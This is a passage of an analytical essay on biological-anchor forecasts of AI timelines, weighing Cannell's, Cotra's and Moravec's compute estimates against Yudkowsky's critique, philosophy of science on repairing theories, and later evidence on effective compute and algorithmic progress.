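The ranking is plausible over fourteen orders of magnitude. It was a bold forecast in 2022, and it has held up. But Cannell chose the examples and judged their intelligence himself. Placing a Minecraft program between a cat and a raven requires a common scale for crafting tools in a game and surviving in a forest, and no such scale exists. Counting neurons alone puts the animals in the same order, so the animals provide little evidence that the length of training also matters.

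The long-finned pilot whale is an awkward case for Cannell's formula because it has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person. Cannell replies that the whale matures faster, that there is less to learn in the open ocean, and above all that language lets people learn from everything their ancestors worked out. The point about language is convincing, but it attributes human achievement to the quality of the data, which his formula leaves out.

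The scores of recent models are hard to square with Cannell's account, on which more training computation should produce a more capable model. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Grok 4 scores 147.4. If GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, Grok 4 took at least seven times as much as GPT-5. The margin of error on Grok 4's score reaches up to 150, so the two might be equal, but on Cannell's account Grok 4 should be well ahead. Grok 4 was not short of data, since xAI pre-trained it on more than any other model had, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Among later models, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks GPT-6 Astra first overall and in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, a difference that total training computation alone cannot explain.

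Cannell can answer most of these cases because he claims only that computation sets a limit for systems that use it efficiently. He even includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing. The condition is sensible, but it weakens the theory as a forecast. Nobody can measure a model's efficiency before seeing the result, so one can always say that a disappointing model used its computation badly. His rule works best for guessing a system's ability to within a few orders of magnitude of computation. It can't be used to determine which of two rival models is better, or whether 500 lifetimes should have been enough.

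### A child's words and a model's tokens

Language models need so much computation partly because they are trained on so much text. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was built on a model trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is more than 100,000 times as many words as the child hears. A person reading four words a second without sleep would need almost 90,000 years to read that much text.

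LeCun made the same complaint about driving, writing that a 17-year-old learns in about 20 hours, whereas companies have billions of hours of recordings and still no car that can drive itself everywhere. According to NDTV, other users replied that the teenager had already had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis carry paying customers.

The 17 years matter because a child learns from much more than words. Cannell estimates that the eyes alone send the brain about 10^7 bits a second after compression, which comes to 10^16 bits in a billion seconds. At ten bits per token, 15 trillion tokens contain only 1.5 × 10^14 bits, so a person takes in more than 60 times as many bits as the model. Yet children born blind learn to speak well, so most of those bits can't be essential for language. The trillions of words also cover law, chemistry, and dozens of human and programming languages that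 no single child learns. The model does learn less efficiently than a child, but a factor of 100,000 overstates the gap.

Researchers have been trying to find out how much of the gap they can close. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 100 million words or fewer. In the first year, the best entries did better on its tests, which were mainly about grammar and language understanding, than some models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though nobody has trained one with the skills of a chemist or a programmer on so few. In the second contest, the organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, even though all had the same limit on words.

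In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University studied how far extra computation can make up for limited data. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computation. Training larger models repeatedly on the same text eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised it. Much stronger penalties on large parameters prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved the results further. They estimated that their baseline method would need about five times as much data to match the combined methods.

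People may need fewer words than language models partly because the brain does more computation per word. If the brain's language areas perform 10^23 operations in a lifetime, a tenth of the lifetime figure for the whole brain, and a person hears, reads and thinks about three billion words, the brain uses about 3 × 10^13 operations per word. GPT-3's training used about 10^12 per token. This thirtyfold difference is far too small to explain the whole gap in the number of words needed, so better methods of learning must explain most of the rest.

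### What it takes to run a trained model

Running a trained model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Many recent models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for any one token, and the active parameters are those that take part. As an illustration, one copy of a model with 100 billion active parameters, producing 50 tokens a second, needs:

2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

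That is 1 per cent of Carlsmith's 10^15. Developers of closed models keep their parameter counts secret, but published figures and guesses give a range.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | Share of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 3.7 × 10^12 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 × 10^13 | 4% |
| Informal guess for Anthropic's largest model of 2026 | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^14 | 13% |

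Long documents raise these figures because the model compares every new token with all the earlier ones. For Llama 3.1, which can handle 128,000 tokens at once, this roughly doubles the computation per token near that limit.

Longer reasoning increases a model's total computation but not its rate. If the illustrative model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it takes almost seven minutes and performs 4 × 10^15 FLOP, as much as a brain performs in four seconds at Carlsmith's rate. The total can be much larger on hard problems. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude, for example, produced a draft of over 250,000 pages. If Claude has 1.3 trillion active parameters, a page holds 500 tokens, and each token of the draft took a thousand tokens of reasoning, the total would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which a brain would take ten years to perform. Developers can also raise the combined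 rate by running many copies at once. A hundred copies of the illustrative model would together reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

These figures count against the claim that AI must match the brain's operation rate before it can do what people do, because a small fraction of that rate is enough for writing, programming and much of mathematics. They don't contradict Carlsmith, who estimated how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed. A defender of the runtime anchor could still say that the other 90 or 99 per cent of the brain's computation provides the judgement that AI lacks. Nobody can rule this out yet, although GPT-5's success with less computation than GPT-4.5 suggests that making models larger is not the only way to improve them.

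Current models are also far smaller than the one Cotra imagined. At a person's reading speed, about five tokens a second, the illustrative model performs 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a ten-thousandth of the 10^16 that Cotra's model performs. Developers reached hundreds of lifetimes of computation by training fairly small networks on as much text as a person would read in thousands of lifetimes.

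Running a model takes so much less computation than training it that the Earth Simulator, a supercomputer from 2002, could probably have run DeepSeek-R1. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, which take up 5.4 terabytes at eight bytes each, and the machine had 10 terabytes of memory. It sustained 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s on Linpack, ten times what the model needs to produce 50 tokens a second, though delays between processors would perhaps have slowed it down. With the trained parameters, its operators could probably have used it to solve competition mathematics problems. Training the model on the same machine, by the same method and on the same text, would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or well over 2,000 years at its Linpack speed.

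## Is the training estimate a correction or a target that moves when missed?

A 2002 supercomputer could probably have run DeepSeek-R1 but would have needed over 2,000 years to train it, so a forecast that counts only the compute for running a model leaves out most of the compute required. Cotra's estimate includes training compute. Yudkowsky thinks she repeated earlier forecasters' mistake with a different number. In his December 2021 dialogue, each forecaster explains that the previous one measured the wrong biological quantity, then measures another.

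In a scene set around 2006, a character called "Somebody on the Internet" adds up the computation in all the brains that existed before modern humans. He gets about 10^43 operations and concludes that AI is a long way off. He says Moravec's one basic mistake was to count the computation that runs a mind and leave out the computation that created it. By 2020, a character who stands for Open Philanthropy has based the estimate on training a neural network instead of on evolution, and thinks this corrects Somebody's mistake. Yudkowsky answers, "That's what the last guy thought he'd done about Moravec's mistaken estimation target."

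He grants that an argument with a single flaw can work once someone fixes it. But he thinks these forecasts share a flaw that counting a different quantity doesn't fix. They all assume that AI builders will need about as much computation as biology did, even though they will use it very differently. He made the same point with his comparison to the brain's 20 watts.

He also finds Cotra's date suspicious. The writer Charles Platt joked in the 1980s that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, exactly thirty years later. If forecasters settle on a date that sounds reasonable, the biological estimate isn't what determines it. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky doubted that a trend line through past forecasts would lie close to thirty years. A reader who fitted one agreed that it didn't, though the match looked tolerable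 once he dropped every forecast later than 2100.

People who used Cotra's framework did not all arrive at thirty years either. Karnofsky's median was forty years, and he knew several people whose medians were fifteen or less. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing each setting in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and getting about 2030. This variation is good evidence against Platt's joke, but it supports a different complaint, that users can get almost any date they already believed in from the framework.

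The charge also requires forecasts that actually failed, and the dialogue contains fewer of these than it seems to. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI in about 2028, and Kurzweil's date was 2029, so neither forecast had failed by 2021. "Somebody" said that AI was not coming soon, which was true for at least the next fifteen years. Apart from the forecasts Yudkowsky made as a teenager, the only biological forecast in the dialogue that had clearly failed was the one he invented for Moravec. The simpler expectation that hardware as fast as the brain would be enough did fail.

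### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky answers that critics mistake the purpose of the anchors, which is to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Suppose a wasteful method of building AI would work if someone could afford it. By the time it becomes affordable, somebody will have used either that method or a cheaper one, so that date is a rough upper limit on when AI will be built. This argument does not assume that AI will use computation as a brain does, or that it will come from neural networks.

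Cotra made the same argument in her report, but she treated her result as a central estimate. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because data and testing would lag behind affordable computation, and too pessimistic about the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. She judged that these and other distortions roughly cancelled out. Critics can therefore fairly judge the report on its date, since it offers one as well as a limit.

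A limit is useful only if the wasteful method would work, and Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't. He expected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size Cotra imagined and trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but they added new kinds of training and never built a network that large, so they have not tested his prediction. Still, the methods of 2020 and their descendants have kept improving for longer than he thought likely.

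Yudkowsky's two criticisms are also in tension, as his Open Philanthropy character points out. If the method might not work however much compute it uses, he can't also say that the estimate is predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates the claims. He says that we can learn very little about the date from Cotra's calculation, and he thinks for other reasons that her dates are too late.

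Even with enough computation, human-level AI could arrive later if another input is scarce. One reader of Karnofsky's reply argued that this input might be suitable data or simulated environments to practise in. Developers of language models were lucky, he said, because people had already written an enormous amount of text to train them on, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for running a company. Another reader replied that money can buy a good deal of data. A firm that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth of that to hire 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. The first reader answered that some tasks are too hard to turn into data at that price.

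### Why give computation pride of place?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies long-term AI forecasts, defended the method in the top-rated comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. AI progress depends on computation, people and time. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, so he thinks computation explains more of the progress and deserves more of a forecaster's effort. He also thought the dialogue presented Moravec's view as cruder than it was, and that the AI boom began when computation reached roughly the level Moravec would have expected, though some years late.

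On this view, a forecast can be useful even if nobody knows which anchor is right. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the twelve orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. While training runs grow tenfold every year, the chance that they first reach it in a given year is about 8 per cent. If growth slows to tenfold a decade, the chance falls below 1 per cent a year. The forecaster should therefore expect AI during the period of fast growth, or possibly much later. The forecaster needs biology only to set the ends of the range. A brain smaller than an insect's is unlikely to be enough, and repeating the whole of evolution should be more than enough.

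Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that even a constant number of researchers can make algorithms much better over time, because their discoveries accumulate. Shulman pointed her to experiments that run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

Paul Christiano reported one such experiment from chess in the same discussion. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A team could have won it for a fiftieth of the computing cost with software about twenty years newer, or for less than a thousandth with newer hardware instead. Hardware mattered more by that measure. But software mattered more for playing as well as the programs of 2015. Faster hardware alone would not have reached that level at any reasonable price, because the old software hardly improves when given more computing power.

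The chess result is relevant to Cotra's calculation, which estimates how much computation a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020. If those methods stop improving at some point, as Fritz did, the answer may be absurdly large or may not exist. Kosoy pressed Kokotajlo on this, and Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough and that Cotra put the chance of that at 50 per cent. Cotra had allowed for the possibility of no answer in the 10 per cent she set aside.

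### What could anyone have known in 1988?

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky defends Moravec for leaving out training compute, an omission that can look careless if training takes so much more compute than running. The Open Philanthropy character suggests that Moravec was "motivatedly credulous". But in 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it. He might adjust how much it valued a knight against a bishop, but there was no long, compute-heavy training phase. Neural networks with more than about three layers could hardly be trained, because the error signal used to adjust the parameters became far too small or far too large as it passed back through the layers.

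Even in 2007, people who believed in learning from large amounts of data had no good way to spend a lot of computation on it. The winning entry that year in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that the team didn't train one big model because bigger networks did not yet give better results. Deep learning changed that, and it began to seem natural to spend millions of times more computation on training a system than on running it.

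He is right that nobody in 1988 could have calculated how much computation a training run of the 2020s would take. But people could see early on that the estimate left out whatever had to produce the program, and that this might take a lot of computation. Moravec himself imagined factory computers that would train robots. By Yudkowsky's own account, someone in about 2006 was adding up the computation evolution had used, before deep learning became the dominant approach.

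Yudkowsky argues that Cotra's quantity suits the methods of her time just as Moravec's suited the methods of his, and he expects the methods to change again. He suggests that people who insist on estimating from biology should at least use two anchors, the computation of all evolution and the computation of one brain. Someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution to get a mind. By 2020 researchers knew a far more efficient way to search for one, which reduced the computation required by some ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should keep moving it towards that of a single brain. He doesn't think anyone can use this to predict a date, but an estimate that assumes today's methods will usually be too high.

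### When is it fair to repair a theory?

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. He thought a repair to a theory was bad if it protected the theory only by making it rule out less. Imre Lakatos judged whole series of theories that share a central assumption. He called a series progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its repairs only explain facts that were already known.

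Astronomy has an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Some astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but nobody ever found it.

AI forecasts rest on the central assumption that the amount of computation biology uses indicates how much AI will need. When computers matched the brain's operation rate without producing human-level AI, forecasters kept this assumption but switched from estimating the compute needed to run such an AI to estimating the compute needed to train it. Whether this change resembles the proposal of Neptune, a planet astronomers then found, or of Vulcan, one they never found, depends on whether forecasters had a reason for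 it besides the failure, whether it rules out any outcome, and whether it has led to any new predictions.

### Did the change have a reason of its own?

There was reason to count training compute even without the failure of earlier forecasts. Companies have to pay for training before they have a model to run, and by 2020 training a leading model already cost millions of dollars. A forecaster who had never heard of Moravec would have included it. Cotra did have the old failures in mind, since she told Filan that earlier forecasts had underestimated how hard it is to find the right program. But she also had evidence from training runs, which anyone could measure.

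The case is weaker for the adjustments that raised the lifetime anchor from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP. Cotra chose the factor of 1,000 partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes. David Schneider-Joseph has pointed out that this penalty would have been the same in 2000 or in 2040. That is a serious objection, because how much computation AI needs depends on what its builders know. In 2000 nobody could have used 10^27 FLOP to train a mind, and by 2040 researchers may need far less. Comparing cameras with eyes therefore can't establish the requirement for 2020 in particular. Data from existing networks, such as the hundred lifetimes of reading that went into GPT-3, are better evidence because they reflect what builders knew at a particular time.

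Cotra added the last factor of ten because transformative AI had not appeared. This was legitimate, although it resembles what Yudkowsky complains about. She removed probability from values that the evidence contradicted, which necessarily raised the median. She also lowered the weight of the anchor that lost the probability, as a forecaster must when making this adjustment. If she had instead shifted the whole distribution upwards and left its weight unchanged, she could never have been proved wrong.

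### What would count against it?

A failed training run rules out less of a forecast when the forecast is centred on a higher compute requirement. Suppose each anchor gives a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and did not produce a transformative model. If an anchor is centred on 10^24 FLOP, the run lies 2.7 orders of magnitude above the centre and rules out 91 per cent of the distribution. If a forecaster then moves the centre to 10^28 FLOP, the same run lies 1.3 orders below it and rules out only 26 per cent.

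But Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, and the methods have improved. The gain is called algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Multiplying actual computation by this gain gives effective compute, which for Grok 4 in 2025 comes to:

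5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms

That rules out 71 per cent, instead of 26 per cent, of the anchor centred on 10^28. The short-horizon anchor loses 17 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and the anchors above it barely change.

| Anchor | Centre, in FLOP | Ruled out by 5 × 10^26 | Ruled out by 1.2 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lifetime | 10^24 | 91% | 99% |
| Lifetime, as adjusted by Cotra | 10^28 | 26% | 71% |
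| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2% | 17% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | practically none | practically none |
| Evolution | 10^41 | practically none | practically none |

The largest training run in history does not affect the long-horizon and evolution anchors, because their centres are almost nine and almost twelve orders of magnitude above it. With Cotra's weights, the run rules out only about 7 per cent of her overall forecast, even after the allowance for better methods, and nearly all of that comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. The lifetime anchor's weight falls from 5 per cent to a little under 2 per cent.

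*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* expresses doubt that her distribution, which covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, should make anyone much less uncertain than before. Yudkowsky is harsher about wide ranges, saying that if the method is wrong, applying it in several ways and averaging the results doesn't help, although with enough spread one of the answers may be right by coincidence.

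Some readers move the target further than the evidence supports. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the lifetime anchor gave a 22 per cent chance that existing computers could already train a transformative model. Because no such model had appeared, he found the evolution anchor, with its median of 2090, more realistic. But ruling out 22 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability lowers its weight by about a fifth, which does not justify preferring an anchor thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

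Delay can still weaken Cotra's forecast, though. The illustrative distributions put half of the total probability below about 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms, which agrees with the 50 per cent that Kokotajlo reported. If effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, a training run would reach that size around 2031, and the absence of transformative AI would then count heavily against the forecast. Growth may not continue at that pace. More than a year after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, Epoch AI still knew of no larger run.

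Critics of moving targets tend to overlook that an early arrival of transformative AI would also count against Cotra's forecast. She gave it only about an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, so an early arrival would undermine her forecast much faster than a late one, whereas forecasts like Moravec's get into trouble when AI is late.

### How the forecast has done since 2020

Scott Alexander, who had summarised the original debate, returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. She expected AI to improve mainly because companies would spend far more on computation, and that is what happened. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

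To find the error, Alexander used a report card that John Crox published in 2025. In it, Crox compared Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up its own development. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. They made a small error by not accounting for longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 per cent a year when it was about 200 per cent.

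Alexander reports that the forecast was for effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. More computation contributed a factor of 3.6 and better methods a factor of 3. Crox's own figures show a larger gap, with growth of about 2.5 times a year expected and 12 times measured. Even with Alexander's figures, after five years AI developers had about 230 times as much effective compute as the forecast implied. At the forecast rate, that growth would have taken more than nine years.

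This is enough to explain most of the difference in dates. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. At steady rates of growth, the time needed to get from there to 10^35 is:

3.6 times a year: about 21 years, or 2041

10.7 times a year: about 11 years, or 2031

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030. Cotra's original date was later than both Crox's and Davidson's, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.

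### Where the algorithmic estimate went wrong

Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, for most anchors. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a simple test like image classification, whereas nobody could yet test an improvement on a transformative model.

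Cotra's caution accounts for the smaller part of the error. Over five years, her growth rate of 30 per cent a year gives a 3.7-fold gain, compared with 13-fold at the rate in her source, Hernandez and Brown's paper, and 243-fold at Epoch AI's rate. Had she used her source's rate unchanged, her estimate would still have been too low by a factor of 18. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the task's difficulty. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy, with most of the simple efficiency gains already made.

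She also limited total progress between 2020 and 2100, to about a hundredfold improvement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. At Epoch AI's rate, developers used up that allowance in a little over four years. The comparison is not exact, because savings in training language models may not carry over in full to a transformative model. But her estimate of the requirement was too high, as Yudkowsky had said it would be.

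Besides disputing the rate, he doubted that one steadily falling number could represent discoveries at all. If the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, he argued, then researchers with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match any result of 2021 with about fifty times the computation. He thought this plainly false, since the networks of 2006 did not improve when enlarged. A faster rate raises that multiple but does not remove the problem, which Christiano also found in chess. Algorithmic progress works as a multiplier only between methods that can both use the extra computation.

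The multiplier has worked fairly well since 2020 because developers kept building on the same kind of network. Alexander sees this as evidence against the view of Yudkowsky, who had expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The only change Alexander considers important began in 2024, when models started to reason at length before answering, and he doesn't think it is large enough to upset a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude.

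A critic on LessWrong replied that this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each major GPT model had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with at most about ten times as much, partly because it reasoned for longer. Another reader answered that long reasoning had given a one-off gain of perhaps two years of progress, but could not keep replacing training because it soon costs more than hiring a person. That seems right for routine work, but less so for problems that no person can solve.

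The dispute is partly about how large a change in method would invalidate the estimate. Yudkowsky wrote in the dialogue that even a small shift within deep learning would spoil Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute needed for training by more than half every two years. His example was a better version of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, though he doubted that this particular design would be the one that mattered. Many leading models now use mixture of experts. Developers stayed with deep learning, as Cotra assumed, but improved it fast enough to meet Yudkowsky's condition for making her numbers useless.

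### Does a good forecast of spending support the anchors?

Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were new, specific and largely correct, which is what Lakatos asked for. But they don't depend on biology. She would have made the same forecasts with any estimate of the computation that a transformative system needs. That estimate is the biological part of the model, and no one can check it until somebody builds such a system.

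Alexander is more generous. He points out that if the model's growth rates are corrected and its anchors are left alone, it gives a date that many forecasters now find reasonable. He admits that this might be luck. The agreement is also between two forecasts, both of which could be wrong.

His account leaves out part of how Crox reached 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research work, and used that to calculate a new requirement for automating the whole economy, 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of the model's 10^36. The two changes together gave late 2028, and an allowance for slower growth in spending brought the average back to 2030. So the requirement moved again, this time down by almost four orders of magnitude, because of what existing models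 could do and not because of anything about the brain.

Alexander also tried to use recent models to choose among the anchors. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Models had progressed from tasks that take seconds or minutes to tasks that take hours, but were still not transformative, so he ruled out Cotra's shortest horizon. But Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets feedback, not the length of the tasks it can complete. A model that learned mostly from feedback on single words can complete a task that would take a person several hours, so METR's results don't show which horizon its training needed.

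The LessWrong critic rejects attempts to rescue the model by changing its inputs. Rough estimates work, he says, when each guess is nearly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if one guess has nothing to do with the question, making the others more accurate doesn't help. His example is the evolution anchor, where tiny worms account for more than 90 per cent of the computation. Alexander had replied to such complaints that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date. The critic thinks anyone who takes the worm calculation seriously should not be trusted with the medium-horizon estimate either.

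But a bad estimate of evolution doesn't make a separate estimate of training wrong. A more direct weakness of the medium horizon is that it rests on a guess that feedback must come after hours or days. Changing that guess to seconds or to a year changes the requirement by more than three orders of magnitude in either direction. With growth of 10.7 times a year, three orders of magnitude take about three years. At the 3.6 times a year that Cotra was said to expect, they take more than five. Faster growth therefore makes the date depend less on the choice of anchor and more on the growth rate.

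Two other critics had seen that the result might depend on a few such rates. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate structure of Cotra's report obscured its reliance on a simple assumption, that computation would keep growing, and he mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast was weak. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered the rates of algorithmic progress and of falling prices as single numbers. Her estimate of the compute required for training spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. If she had also given these rates ranges, as she did for the anchors, the model would have shown a larger chance of AI before 2030.
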